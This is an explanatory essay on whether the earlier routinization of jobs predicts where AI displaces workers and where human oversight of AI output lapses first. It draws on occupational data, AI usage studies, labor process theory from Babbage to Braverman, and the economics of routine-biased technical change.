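# Does the earlier routinization of human work predict where AI replaces people and where oversight is lost first?

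## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Routinization is the process of making work repeatable and rule-bound, so that different people do it in much the same way. Managers routinized factories, offices and call centers long before artificial intelligence (AI) could draft a letter or write a program. Many writers expect AI to replace people first in jobs that were already routinized, and expect human control over the results to lapse there first too. They reason that once a job consists of fixed steps and recorded numbers, little remains to be worked out before a machine can do it. Sociologists, economists and AI researchers have each developed a version of this idea, but they disagree about which property of the job matters.

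Two office jobs show the difficulty. A call-center agent reads from a script while software times each call. A programmer chooses how to build a feature, writes the code, and runs automatic tests that show within minutes whether it works. In the customer service representatives profile on O\*NET OnLine, which publishes the US government's occupational data, 63 percent of respondents rate repeating the same tasks as extremely important to the job, and 73 percent face strict deadlines every day. In the site's *Software Developers* profile, 13 percent have daily deadlines, and 87 percent report some or a lot of freedom to make decisions. The agent's job usually requires a high school diploma, while the developer's usually requires a four-year degree.

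AI seems likely to reach the call-center agent before the programmer, because the employer has already written down what the agent should say and decided what counts as a good call. But the programmer's tests also matter, because they let an AI system write code, fail and try again a hundred times before anyone looks. Success on a call is harder to judge, since a caller who hangs up satisfied may ring back next week with the same problem.

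Early usage data do not settle whether routinization predicts where AI replaces people. *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, combines the company's usage records with estimates of what AI can do. Computer programmers had the highest coverage score, 75 percent. Customer service representatives came second, with a score listed in *The AI Skills Shift* (2026) as 70 percent. US statistics count programmers separately from software developers, and programmers often code to a specification that someone else drew up, so the gap in discretion between programmers and customer service representatives is probably narrower than the developers' profile suggests. Still, programming is much less scripted than customer service, and the two jobs have the highest scores.

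### Five features of routinized work

The word "routinized" covers five features that often go together but need not.

Repetition means doing the same task many times. An eye surgeon may remove cataracts all day, which is as repetitive as most clerical work, but still needs years of training and the authority to change course during an operation. Written procedure means that someone has written down the steps beforehand. Airline crews carry written checklists for emergencies that most of them will never face, so the strictest procedures can cover tasks that people rarely perform. Workers have restricted discretion when they lack the authority to decide what to do or to depart from a rule. A builder's helper has restricted discretion even though the foreman gives the orders aloud and the tasks keep changing.

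A job has low skill requirements when it takes little training and experience. Dog walking is an example, yet the walker picks the route and the pace. A job has measured output when a recorded number captures the result. Workers in such jobs can also have wide discretion. A salesperson on commission decides whom to call and what to say, while the employer watches the monthly total. Similarly, a programmer can decide how to write code that automatic tests will check.

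Occupational data confirm that these features vary partly independently. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (Yu, 2026) splits the O\*NET ratings that describe "dull" work into two scores, one for repetition and machine pacing and one for restricted discretion. The two correlate at 0.44 across occupations, so either one accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other. On one of Yu's two measures of AI exposure, the more exposed occupations clearly scored lower on restricted discretion, while the estimate for repetition was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, a pattern that a single "dullness" score would have hidden.

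The label "routine" can also mislead. *The routine content of occupations*, by Marcolin, Miroudot and Squicciarini, builds an index of routine intensity for 20 countries from workers' answers about whether they can change the type and sequence of their tasks. The index therefore measures discretion, and it is only loosely associated with low skill. Workers who make decisions often may still have to follow set rules when making them. In the customer service profile, 68 percent of respondents make decisions every day that affect other people or the company's money or reputation, yet 30 percent report limited freedom to decide.

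The question also concerns *earlier* routinization, which is a change over time. Deskilling, for example, means redesigning a job so that it needs less skill. Dog walking was never deskilled because it was always easy to learn. A score for how routine a job is today does not show whether the job was deskilled or was always easy to learn, so testing theories about what managers did to a job requires evidence about its past.

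### Four outcomes

"AI reaches a job" is just as loose a phrase, and it can refer to any of four outcomes.

AI exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published a widely used scale in 2023. It scores a task 1 if a language model alone could double the speed of the work, 0.5 if the model would need additional software to do so, and 0 otherwise. A task can score high even if nobody has used AI to do it.

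Observed use is how much people actually use AI for an occupation's tasks, as measured by surveys or usage logs. The gap between exposure and observed use can be wide. Massenkoff and McCrory put the exposure of computer and mathematical occupations at 94 percent of tasks and Claude's coverage at 33 percent. Authorizing drug refills has the maximum exposure score of 1, but they had never seen Claude do it. Laws, missing software and required human checks can all limit use. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) found that 93 percent of 872 occupations had at least one exposed task, and 64 percent had at least one task that AI carried out in usage records.

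In their coverage scores, Massenkoff and McCrory count a task only if AI could in theory speed it up and Claude's work-related traffic shows enough of it. They give full weight to tasks Claude performs by itself and half weight to tasks where it assists a person. So the programmers' 75 percent does not mean that AI does three quarters of their work. The usage records also come from one company's products.

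Displacement is a fall in the employment or hiring of people for work that AI now does. The definition includes hiring because employers can shrink an occupation without dismissing anyone. *Working with AI* (Anthropic, 2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, reports few layoffs but reduced hiring. A study that counted only dismissals or unemployment would have missed most of that reduction. Heavy use of AI does not always lead to displacement. If AI makes a service cheaper, customers may buy more of it, and the employer may need as many people as before. Effects also vary by country. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of the evidence, reports that US companies adopting AI cut their hiring of junior employees by 13 percent, while effects in Denmark stayed below 1 percent.

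Meaningful oversight is human review by someone with the information, time, skill and authority to change the result. People can lose it without losing their jobs. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes a company whose staff work alongside many AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. By August 2026, interactive agents' hours outnumbered employees' hours six to one. Employees still had jobs, and hiring managers increasingly looked for autonomy and judgment, but reading everything their agents produced would have taken even non-technical employees half the working week. Oversight can also survive when many jobs are lost. For example, an insurer might replace fifty claims clerks with AI and keep five people with the time and authority to overturn its decisions.

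For this reason, a finding about exposure cannot substitute for one about control. Yu points out that exposure scores describe technical requirements but not who chooses to delegate a task or who can override the system.

### The two claims and what would count against them

The first claim is that, within the work AI can already do, AI displaces people from routinized work before other work. Without that limit the claim would be false. Dishwashing is about as repetitive as work gets, but a language model can't do it, and dishwashers are among the workers for whom Massenkoff and McCrory found no coverage at all. The limited claim predicts that employment or hiring falls earliest in the jobs that were most repetitive, most scripted or most closely supervised. Dated employment records would count against it if they showed earlier or deeper falls in work with wide discretion than in routinized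 work of similar exposure.

The hypothesis would also be weakened if routinized jobs went first only because their output is easy to measure, or because their verification cost (what it takes for a person to establish that an output is correct) is low. These explanations could be separated by comparing scripted work whose results are hard to judge with discretionary work, like much programming, whose results are easy to test. If the easily tested work goes first whether or not it was routinized earlier, then routinization was a proxy for how easily results can be checked.

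The second claim is that people lose meaningful oversight first in routinized work. Its defenders can point out that workers who must follow rules get little practice in questioning results, and that handling-time targets leave them no time to do so. One can just as easily argue that routinization helps oversight, because a written procedure gives reviewers a standard to check against, while an expert without one may approve a fluent answer without scrutiny. The claim would be weaker if people in high-discretion work stopped checking AI output as early as people in routinized work did, or accepted as many of its errors. It would also be weaker if reviewers in routinized offices kept catching and reversing the AI's mistakes.

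Testing this claim requires knowing how much oversight people had before AI was introduced. The script-bound agent may never have had the authority to change an outcome. If so, AI removed no oversight from that job, though a supervisor may have lost some. The test also requires comparing workplaces, because a scandal over automated decisions in a welfare office can show that oversight failed there but not that it failed there first.

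### How researchers score occupations

Most large comparisons in this field use O\*NET, the Occupational Information Network, which describes each occupation with a list of tasks and ratings of working conditions, skills and training. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) counts 923 occupations and 18,796 occupation-task pairs in version 30.2. The US Department of Labor collects new data on about 200 occupations a year from workers who fill in standardized questionnaires. One question reads: "How much decision making freedom, without supervision, does the job offer?" Researchers average the answers on a five-point scale.

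Researchers score an occupation's exposure by rating each task and averaging the ratings. Massenkoff and McCrory weight the average by time, so an occupation's score is R = Σ(wᵢ × rᵢ) / Σwᵢ, where rᵢ is the score of task i and wᵢ is the share of working time it takes. Suppose an agent spends 60 percent of the day answering inquiries (scored 1), 30 percent keeping records (0.5) and 10 percent settling disputes (0). The agent's score is 0.60 + 0.15 + 0 = 0.75. The average doesn't show that settling disputes scored 0, and disputes may be the part of the job where judgment matters most.

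The database has limits that affect both claims. According to O\*NET's account of its methods, the survey team aims for 20 completed copies of each questionnaire per occupation and may stop at 15. The estimates are meant to distinguish between occupations and do not capture every difference between jobs in different industries. A customer service representative at a small family firm and one in a large call center share a single profile. The working-conditions questions in the profiles of both occupations ask about repetition, pace and freedom to decide, but none asks whether the worker follows a written script or works to a recorded target. The data that researchers use most therefore contain almost no information about two of the five features.

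Occupation averages also miss changes inside a job. Eurofound's *Fewer routine jobs but more routine work* compared 1995 with 2015 in fifteen European countries. The shrinking share of highly routine jobs should have lowered average repetitiveness by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, but the average that workers reported rose by 2.2 points. Jobs classed as non-routine had evidently become more repetitive.

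### Why a correlation across occupations is not a cause

If routine occupations turn out to have higher AI exposure or slower job growth, their routineness may not be the cause, because occupations differ in many ways at once. In Yu's study, each standard deviation of exposure to language models was associated with a score 0.34 standard deviations lower on an index of dull, dirty and dangerous conditions. The difference shrank to 0.09 when Yu compared occupations with similar demands for climbing, kneeling, bending and standing. Most of the apparent link between AI and pleasant working conditions therefore reflected the fact that desk jobs involve little physical work. Yu does not treat even the adjusted figure as a causal effect. The ratings of working conditions and the exposure scores also both draw on O\*NET, so they are not independent evidence when they agree.

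Timing provides another check. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, scored 19,265 O\*NET task statements by whether the worker mainly produces a first output (execution) or judges whether an output is right (evaluation). White-collar occupations heavy in execution had slower employment growth in every period since 2012, a decade before language models came into wide use, and the gap showed no break after 2022. Most of the gap was between broad families of occupations, so differences in trade, schooling or demand could explain it as well as AI could. Gan concludes that the design does not establish an effect of AI. Better evidence would come from following the same kind of job before and after an employer adopts AI, and comparing it with similar jobs at employers that did not.

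## The sociological theory that standardized work is prepared for machines

Labor process theory gives a causal reason why routinized work might go to machines first. The tradition, which began with Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), studies how managers gain control over the way people work. In brief, it argues that managers break a skilled job into small tasks and take over the planning, which leaves work simple enough, and instructions complete enough, for a machine to take over. However, the original texts mostly explain how employers get cheaper labor, and the step from cheaper labor to machines is the weakest part of the argument.

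### Paying only for the skill each step needs

Charles Babbage, an English mathematician who designed mechanical calculators, published *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* in 1832. Adam Smith had attributed the benefits of dividing labor to the dexterity workers gain, the time they save by not switching tasks, and the machines they invent. Babbage thought Smith had left out the most important cause, which is that an employer who splits up a job can buy exactly as much skill or strength as each step needs. An employer who gives the whole job to one person must hire someone who can do the hardest step and pay that person's rate for the easy steps too.

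Babbage calculated the labor cost of making pins. Ten people, working one after another, spent a little over seven and a half hours on a pound of pins and together earned just under 13 pence for it. The man who tinned the pins earned 6 shillings a day. The women who fixed the heads earned 1 shilling and 3 pence a day, and their step took more than half the total time. If the tinner had done every step himself at the same speed, the labor would have cost about 46 pence.

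That saving needs no machinery, so Babbage connected the division of labor to machines with a separate argument. A worker who does one simple operation all day is likely to think of a better tool for it, and once every step has its own simple tool, someone can join the tools to a single source of power. He warned that this takes knowledge of engineering and skill in mechanical drawing, and he thought a shortage of both had contributed to many early failures in manufacturing.

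Babbage described an American pin-making machine that cut and ground wire much as hand workers did, but formed each head by squeezing the end of the pin. Hand workers had coiled a separate piece of wire for each head and hammered it into place. The inventor had removed this step, the slowest, instead of copying it, so the division of hand labor was at most a partial guide to the machine's design.

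Babbage's better example comes from office work. In revolutionary France, Gaspard de Prony had to produce an enormous set of mathematical tables. Five or six leading mathematicians chose the formulas, seven or eight people who knew mathematics well turned them into numbers, and sixty to eighty others completed the tables using only addition and subtraction. Nine-tenths of this last group knew no other arithmetic, and they usually made fewer errors than colleagues who knew more. Babbage expected a calculating engine to replace the whole group. He never finished his engine, and people went on computing tables for another century.

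De Prony's arrangement also made errors easier to catch. Two workshops did the same calculations separately and compared results, and the people who handed out the sums could check the answers without redoing them. Routinization helped oversight here, though the calculators had no part in deciding whether the method was right.

### Moving knowledge from workers to managers

In *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor started from how little managers knew about the work they directed. Workers learned their methods by word of mouth, he wrote, and might use fifty or a hundred different ways to do each element of a job. He wanted managers to collect this knowledge and reduce it to "rules, laws, and formulae". Planners would then give each worker instructions, usually in writing and at least a day ahead, that fixed what to do, how to do it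 and how long it should take. A worker who met the time limit earned a bonus of 30 to 100 percent. Taylor argued that workers could not be expected to write such rules themselves, because they lacked the time and had an interest in keeping their discoveries secret.

Taylor's best-known example is the loading of pig iron at the Bethlehem Steel Company. He reported that a laborer he called Schmidt went from loading about 12.5 tons a day to 47 by lifting, walking and resting exactly when told, while his pay rose from $1.15 to $1.85 a day. On those figures, the wage cost of loading a ton fell from about 9 cents to about 4. The historians Charles Wrege and Amedeo Perroni later found that Taylor had embellished much of the story, so the numbers are better read as an illustration of his aims. Schmidt still carried the iron by hand under the new system, and a lower wage cost per ton gave managers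 less reason to buy a loading machine.

### Separating conception from execution

Braverman, a former coppersmith and pipefitter, combined Babbage's point about price with Taylor's about knowledge. Monthly Review's *Braverman, Monopoly Capital, and AI* sets out the three principles he found in Taylor: managers detach the work from workers' skills, separate conception (deciding what to do and how) from execution, and use their monopoly of knowledge to control each step. Braverman expected employers to keep doing this whether or not skilled workers were scarce, because people who understand only their own step are cheaper and easier to direct. In an earlier book that Braverman quoted, Taylor still expected to need machine operators, but he hoped that cheaper "men of smaller caliber and attainments" would one day run almost all the machines in a shop.

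Braverman comes closest to the preparation argument in his chapter on machinery. He argues that machines let managers achieve the control they had earlier sought through organization and discipline. His main example is the numerically controlled machine tool, which cuts metal according to a program. A programmer in an office makes decisions that a machinist used to make at the lathe, so the machine carries Taylor's separation further.

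Separating conception from execution also produces records. The Next Layer's review of Braverman's book, also titled *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, quotes his description of these records as "the paper replica of production". Such a replica would help anyone trying to automate a job, but in that passage Braverman is explaining that the number of office workers grew because somebody had to produce and process the paper.

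He did not claim that standardization must come before machinery, and neither did Karl Marx, his main theoretical source. In *Marx's Economic Manuscripts of 1861-63*, Marx wrote that machinery "by no means always arises from manufacture", his word for workshops where manual work was already divided among workers.

Braverman also did not think that machines had to leave degraded jobs behind. A single machine now performs all the steps that Smith's pin-makers divided among themselves. In a passage that Monthly Review quotes, he suggests that a group of workers could therefore share the engineering, repair and operation of such machines, with nobody stuck at one function for life. He blamed capitalism, not the machinery, for the continued division of labor. His theory is thus mainly about who controls the work, and it does not predict when machines will replace the people doing it.

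### Autonomy, consent and kinds of control

Other researchers in the same tradition soon objected that employers do not always want to take away workers' discretion. In *Industry and Labour* (1977), the economist Andrew Friedman distinguished direct control, which relies on close supervision, from "responsible autonomy", in which managers give workers status and some freedom in the hope that they will use it in the firm's interest. Friedman thought managers used responsible autonomy especially with workers whose skills or collective strength made them hard to replace.

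This makes the theory hard to test. If managers first routinize and later automate the jobs of people with little bargaining power, routinization and automation will be correlated even if routinization did nothing to make automation easier. Braverman's reply to the point about autonomy was that schemes to enrich jobs are a style of management that leaves the worker's position unchanged. Employers can indeed withdraw the freedom they grant, but people can use discretion while they have it, and a machine that replaces them still has to handle whatever they used it for.

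The sociologist Michael Burawoy took a job as a machine operator in a Chicago-area engine plant and described it in *Manufacturing Consent* (1979). Operators on piece rates played a game they called "making out", in which they tried to reach the output that earned a bonus and cultivated the workers who supplied tools and materials. They usually reported no more than 140 percent of the standard, because higher figures might have led managers to raise it. The plant's records of each operator's production therefore depended partly on what operators chose to report. Burawoy argued that playing such a game leads people to accept its rules, so employers can get cooperation without constant coercion. He agreed that managers had narrowed the limits within which operators worked, but thought operators had gained choices inside those limits.

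The economist Richard Edwards described three kinds of control in *Contested Terrain* (1979). A boss can direct people personally, machinery can set their pace, or a company can govern them through written rules, job grades and promotion ladders. Only the third kind depends on written rules, and it can cover varied, well-paid office work. Tight control therefore does not guarantee the simple, documented tasks that the preparation argument depends on.

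Partly because of such objections, many labor process scholars stopped treating deskilling as a general law. Paul Thompson's influential 1990 restatement of the theory kept the claim that employers need some control over work, but left open how they would get it.

### Did average skill fall?

Whether twentieth-century work became less skilled overall is a separate dispute. The sociologist Kenneth Spenner, who reviewed the American research in 1983, distinguished changes within jobs from shifts of employment between them, and found little evidence of a large net change. Case studies showed some jobs gaining skill and others losing it. He also distinguished the complexity of work from the worker's autonomy. In Britain, Duncan Gallie reported in 1991 that about half of employees thought their jobs had come to need more skill over the previous five years, while fewer than one in ten thought they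 needed less. People may be reluctant to say their own work has become easier, but that alone can't explain so large a difference.

Braverman had anticipated such statistics. He pointed out that census officials classed machine operators as semi-skilled more or less by definition, so a farm laborer who moved to an assembly line appeared to gain skill even if the new job took only a few days to learn. The economist Paul Sweezy, who wrote the book's foreword, admitted that he had once believed in a great decline in unskilled labor, which he now called a "myth". Braverman's objection applies to census categories, but it is weaker against workers' own reports about the same job.

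Adler, in *Marx, Machines, and Skill*, disputed the intellectual history as well, questioning the common view that Marx expected machinery to reduce skill.

Average skill matters less to the question of where AI replaces people than either side supposed. If managers deskill a group of jobs and machines then eliminate them, the average skill of the remaining jobs rises, even though events followed the preparation argument's prediction. A falling average would not confirm the argument either, because deskilled jobs might be multiplying without machines replacing them.

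### Hidden discretion

A more damaging objection is that routinized jobs are less routine than they look. When workers "work to rule", they protest by following the official procedures exactly, and output drops. James Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) describes such a protest at the machinery maker Caterpillar, where employees went back to the procedures that engineers had specified and gave up the faster ones they had worked out themselves. If written instructions were complete, following them would not reduce output. However, the protests do not measure how much discretion a job normally takes, and workers choose this tactic where they expect it to be effective.

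In *The ‘Future of Employment’ on the Shop Floor*, the sociologist Sabine Pfeiffer (2018) tried to measure the missing part. The paper first describes workers on a highly automated German car assembly line who supervise eight robots and step in 20 to 30 times a day. Sometimes they fix a fault, but more often they prevent one, using what they know about wear, earlier breakdowns and how materials respond to temperature. A production record that lists only stoppages would leave out most of this work.

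She then built an index from 18 items in a 2012 survey of workers in Germany. Three items cover how often people solve problems and make decisions, seven cover unpredictable situations, and seven cover recent changes at work that came with more stress. The last item, how much in-house training the job requires, is a multiplier between 0 and 1. Of the 17,479 people with a score, 74 percent were above 0.5. Most machine-related occupations averaged between 0.5 and 0.63. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne had forecast at least a 90 percent chance of computerization for most comparable American occupations.

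The index has two weaknesses here. Pfeiffer counts time pressure and rising stress as signs that a job draws on experience, but an employer who speeds up a repetitive job also produces both. The multiplier sets the score to zero wherever training in the firm counts for nothing, so the results partly describe Germany's system of vocational training. Some of the expected ranking of jobs also remains. Machine feeders and production workers without a specific trade scored below 0.5, and people with no formal qualification averaged 0.38, against 0.64 for technicians and 0.61 for graduates. The study gives good reason to distrust the label "routine" for skilled production workers, but less reason to think that all jobs involve the same amount of hidden discretion. Pfeiffer did not offer the index as a forecast of automation.

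Hidden discretion makes a job more expensive to automate, because somebody must still deal with the exceptions. If the employer automates the job anyway, it may lose oversight by removing people who were correcting errors even though nobody had assigned them to.

### Why cheap labor can delay automation

Standardization also makes workers cheaper, which gives employers less reason to replace them. The main parts of this argument come from the legal scholar Brishen Rogers (2020), whose *The Law and Political Economy of Workplace Technological Change* distinguishes technology that raises productivity from technology that increases an employer's power over workers. Employers who cannot see how hard people are working may pay above the market rate, so that workers value the job and fear losing it. Cheap monitoring removes that reason for higher pay. Simpler tasks lower pay further, because more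 people can do them. Rogers cites a study of the online labor platform Freelancer, where the price of projects billed by time fell by almost 7 percent after the platform began tracking keystrokes and similar activity.

Rogers mostly reverses the link to automation, arguing that employers have more reason to invest in productivity when the law prevents them from cutting wages or increasing their power over workers. He points out that American call centers divided work narrowly and disciplined staff tightly, while German ones, where elected works councils limited monitoring, gave staff broader skills and more discretion. German companies under a stricter form of worker representation also used more capital relative to labor. The two countries differ in many other ways, so these comparisons give the mechanism some support but don't isolate it.

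The overall effect could go either way. In an invented example, an employer can pay a worker 28 an hour or automate the same work for 30. Standardizing the job lowers the cost of automating to 18 but also lowers the wage, so automating is cheaper only if the wage stays above 18.

| Invented case | Worker, per hour | Automation, per hour | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before standardization | 28 | 30 | Worker |
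| After, if the wage falls to 16 | 16 | 18 | Worker |
| After, if the wage falls to 22 | 22 | 18 | Automation |

Standardization strengthens the case for automating only if it cuts the cost of automation by more than it cuts the wage. When both fall by 12, to 18 for automation and 16 for the worker, the worker remains 2 cheaper. A minimum wage of 20 would rule out the fall to 16 and make automation cheaper. Hidden discretion could reverse the last case. If handling the exceptions cost another 5 an hour, automation would cost 23, and the employer would keep the worker at 22.

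The theory therefore does not predict whether standardized work is automated first. The wage effect matters most when the worker and the machine cost nearly the same, as they often do with industrial machinery. If an AI system could do the work for 2 an hour, even a wage of 16 would protect nobody, and the employer's decision would depend on the cost of setting up the system and checking its output.

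Braverman saw part of this himself, arguing that workers displaced from mechanized industries kept wages low elsewhere, which encouraged investment in businesses that relied on masses of low-paid hand labor.

Employers may also try to automate work that has not been standardized. Rogers argues that companies have an incentive to automate the tasks that give workers bargaining power. In the nineteenth century, the manufacturer Cyrus McCormick installed molding machines that cost more and worked less precisely than the best available, but they helped him keep a union out of his plant. On this account, skilled and well-paid work is an attractive target because managers have not yet been able to make it cheaper.

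Technology can also come first and deskill the work, as in two examples from Rogers. At Amazon, robots took over carrying shelves through the warehouse, and the remaining workers now stand and pick items with little relief. Uber's navigation software replaced the knowledge of streets that had given taxi drivers some bargaining power, and almost anyone could then do the job. Someone who measured these jobs afterward would find routine work alongside automation and could easily conclude that the routine had come first.

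### Disagreements about AI

Labor process scholars who write about AI draw different conclusions from these arguments. Matteo Pasquinelli stays closest to Babbage in *The Eye of the Master* (2023), where he argues that the division of labor drives the development of technology and traces AI back to that division. Monthly Review builds on his account but predicts insecure work more than a general loss of jobs. It cites the 100,000 temporary and contract workers who scanned books for Google, and an estimate that at least 41 million Americans do some gig work. Those figures show that many people work on insecure terms, but not that AI is the reason.

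The same essay still expresses the hope that automation could reunite work that employers had divided. A programmer who uses AI agents to design, write and test a whole program has in one sense recombined the stages. But if the programmer no longer understands the design, conception has again moved away from the worker, this time into a system that the employer may not understand either. Rogers emphasized monitoring and scheduling instead, partly because he doubted in 2020 that machine learning could replace much human judgment. Language models have since made that forecast outdated for much office work, but his argument about wages does not depend on it.

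The older disputes have also continued. Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) revisited the accusation that Braverman was nostalgic for craft work, which he had tried to answer in his book's introduction. By 2026 some Marxists were complaining that academic research on the labor process had dropped the political commitments that first motivated it.

Taylor's planners had to study the workers in their own plant before they could write rules for the work. Developers train a language model on text from very many people, including lawyers, doctors and programmers whose employers never reduced their work to a script. So an employer can buy a system that already does parts of a job nobody in the company has standardized. That would help explain why programmers rank beside customer service representatives in AI use, but it also means employers may no longer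 need to routinize work before they automate it.

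## The economic theory that computers replace routine tasks

The economists Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) argued in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* that computers replace people in tasks that follow explicit rules and make people more productive in tasks that need problem-solving or complicated communication. They started from what computers can do, whereas labor process theorists started from what managers want from workers. Economists call the resulting shift in employment routine-biased technical change, and many later forecasts of automation relied on this idea.

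### A falling price and two kinds of work

The theory rests on a small model in which an economy produces output Q from routine and non-routine work:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−b) × L_N^b

L_R is routine labor, L_N is non-routine labor and C is computer capital, all in units of effective work. The number b, between 0 and 1, is the weight of non-routine work in production. The bracket adds computers and routine labor together, so a unit of routine work is worth the same to an employer whichever one supplies it. Non-routine labor multiplies the bracket, so more routine input from either source makes non-routine work more valuable, much as a quick search of past cases makes a lawyer's research more valuable.

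The only thing that changes in the model is the price of computing, p. No employer will pay a routine worker more than it costs to have a computer do the same amount, so the routine wage equals p. Employers buy computing until the last unit adds as much output as it costs. If θ is the amount of routine input per unit of non-routine labor, (L_R + C)/L_N, then

p = (1−b) × θ^(−b), and the non-routine wage is b × θ^(1−b).

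Suppose b is 0.5 and the price of computing falls from 0.50 to 0.25, so that θ rises from 1 to 4. The routine wage halves, from 0.50 to 0.25, and the non-routine wage doubles, from 0.50 to 1.00. More generally, each 1 percent fall in the price of computing raises the ratio of non-routine to routine pay by about 1/b percent, or 2 percent in this example.

People in the model do whichever kind of work pays them more. An example with three invented people, each able to supply 10 units of routine work, shows how the fall in price affects workers.

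| Non-routine units the worker could supply instead | Pay before | Pay after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 (routine) | 2.50 (routine) |
| 5 | 5 (routine) | 5 (non-routine) |
| 12 | 6 (non-routine) | 12 (non-routine) |

The first worker stays in routine work at half the pay, the second switches and earns the same as before, and the third earns more without changing anything. Fewer people now do routine work, but the economy uses more of it relative to non-routine work, with computers supplying the difference. That counts as displacement, but nobody in the model is ever unemployed. Real workers may need months or years to switch as the second worker does, and some never manage it.

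Adding L_R and C also assumes that a unit of routine work done by a computer is as good as one done by a person and needs no checking, so the model leaves out oversight.

### Scoring occupations

Testing the theory requires a number for how routine each occupation is. David Autor and David Dorn published a widely used one in 2013, the index of routine-task intensity:

RTI = ln(routine) − ln(manual) − ln(abstract)

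"Manual" here means physical work that needs constant adjustment, such as driving, and "abstract" means managing and solving problems. An occupation that scores 6 for routine, 2 for manual and 1.5 for abstract tasks has an index of ln 6 − ln 2 − ln 1.5. This equals ln(6 / (2 × 1.5)), or ln 2, which is about 0.69. An occupation with a routine score of 3 and the same other scores would have an index of 0.

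If all three scores double, to 12, 4 and 3, the index drops from 0.69 to 0, even though the mix of tasks is the same. The index is useful for ranking occupations, but it does not measure what share of a job is routine.

The scores came from the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, the predecessor of O\*NET, for which government examiners visited workplaces and rated more than 12,000 detailed occupations. Autor and colleagues had picked two of its ratings to represent routine work: how far a job requires people to meet set limits, tolerances or standards, and how much finger dexterity it requires. Both are rough proxies. Surgeons, for example, also need finger dexterity, though their work is not routine in the theory's sense.

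The index does not show whether a routine comes from the task itself or from a manager. Adding up a column of figures follows fixed rules in any office, whereas a sales call follows them only if a manager has written a script. The index also provides little information on whether anyone measures the output. The rating for standards comes closest, since a result can fail to meet a standard, but it does not show whether the employer records results or judges workers by them.

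An index that gives each occupation one fixed score also misses change within a job. In 1976, a government handbook described secretaries as people who typed, took shorthand and dealt with callers. The 2000 edition described them as training new staff and doing research on the internet. Autor and colleagues tried to capture such changes by comparing the 1977 and 1991 versions of the dictionary. They estimated that changes within occupations accounted for almost 40 percent of computers' contribution to the rising demand for college-educated workers since 1980.

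### Rules that a programmer could write

In this theory, a task is routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, whether or not the task is repetitive or dull. Monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line was routine. Driving through city traffic and reading a scrawled check were not, although many people did both every day with little thought.

The definition came from how computers worked. Autor and colleagues compared them to the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from instructions punched into cards. The loom could weave a picture as complicated as a silk portrait of Jacquard, which took more than 10,000 cards, but somebody had to specify every step beforehand. A programmer likewise had to state what the computer should do in each situation that might arise.

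People often cannot state the rules they follow. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people recognize a friend's face at once but could not explain how in enough detail for a stranger to do it. Autor later named this problem Polanyi's paradox. It limited the theory to tasks whose rules people could state, because a programmer could not write instructions for the others.

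Employers sometimes automated nonroutine work by changing the task instead of codifying what the worker knew. Autor and colleagues cited Herbert Simon, who observed in 1960 that controlling a machine's environment can substitute for making the machine flexible. A machine that cannot find a part lying at a random angle may work well if every part arrives in the same position. Autor and colleagues also noted that cash machines took over much of bank tellers' work, even though the machines could not check a signature or chat with customers.

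### Programs that learn from examples

With machine learning, developers don't have to state the rules. They can build a system that recognizes skin cancer without explaining what a cancerous mole looks like. They collect photographs with known diagnoses and let an algorithm adjust the program's internal numbers until its answers match the diagnoses. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson write that AI has "arguably overcome Polanyi's paradox", a notable concession because Autor helped create the original theory.

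Economists disagree about what machine-learning systems learn. In 2014, Autor described them as inferring the rules that people apply but can't state. On that view, the tasks had been routine all along. Susskind (2018), in *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Technology in Economics*, objects that machines often arrive at rules unlike any that people use. His examples include a Stanford system, trained on about 129,000 cases, that classified skin cancers as accurately as dermatologists, and AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In their second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, a move that experts had long considered bad, and won the game.

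The skin-cancer system is weak evidence for his point, because it could match dermatologists' answers by using the same cues they do. The Go program is a better example, especially since a later version learned without any human games. Language models may be closer to Autor's description, since they learn largely from what people have written. Each account could be right about different systems.

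Susskind proposes replacing "routine" with "routinisable", meaning that a machine could do the task by following some routine, whether or not a person would do it that way. The 2003 theory then becomes the special case in which the machine has to copy human rules. This fixes the error but gives up most of the theory's power to predict. If we can tell that a task is routinisable only after a machine has done it, we can't use the term to predict which tasks will be automated next.

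He also lists forecasts that technology overtook. The 2003 paper treated driving as out of reach for computers, and an early driverless car appeared two years later. In 2015, Autor wrote that computers could not readily identify a bird from a fleeting glimpse, and an app for it came out the same year. The boundary that Autor and colleagues drew moved much faster than their readers expected, but they had not called it permanent. They had written that the need for explicit instructions was a limit "at present", and had mentioned neural networks in a footnote as a technology under development.

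Whether a machine's rules resemble human ones matters little for displacement but more for oversight. The expert systems of the 1980s followed rules that a specialist had stated, so a reviewer could trace a decision back to those rules. Autor and Thompson write that computers now "know more than they can tell us". Someone reviewing a learned system usually cannot trace its decisions to stated rules and has to judge the results instead.

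### What the theory still predicts

The model's algebra still holds after this change because it doesn't depend on why a computer can do the work inside the bracket. L_R can stand for any work that machines do as well as people. Pay for that work still falls toward the cost of the machine, and people who do work that machines can't do still gain when more of the work in the bracket gets done. But without codifiability as the test, the model no longer predicts which tasks belong in the bracket, so it gives no reason to expect a scripted call to be automated before an unscripted piece of programming.

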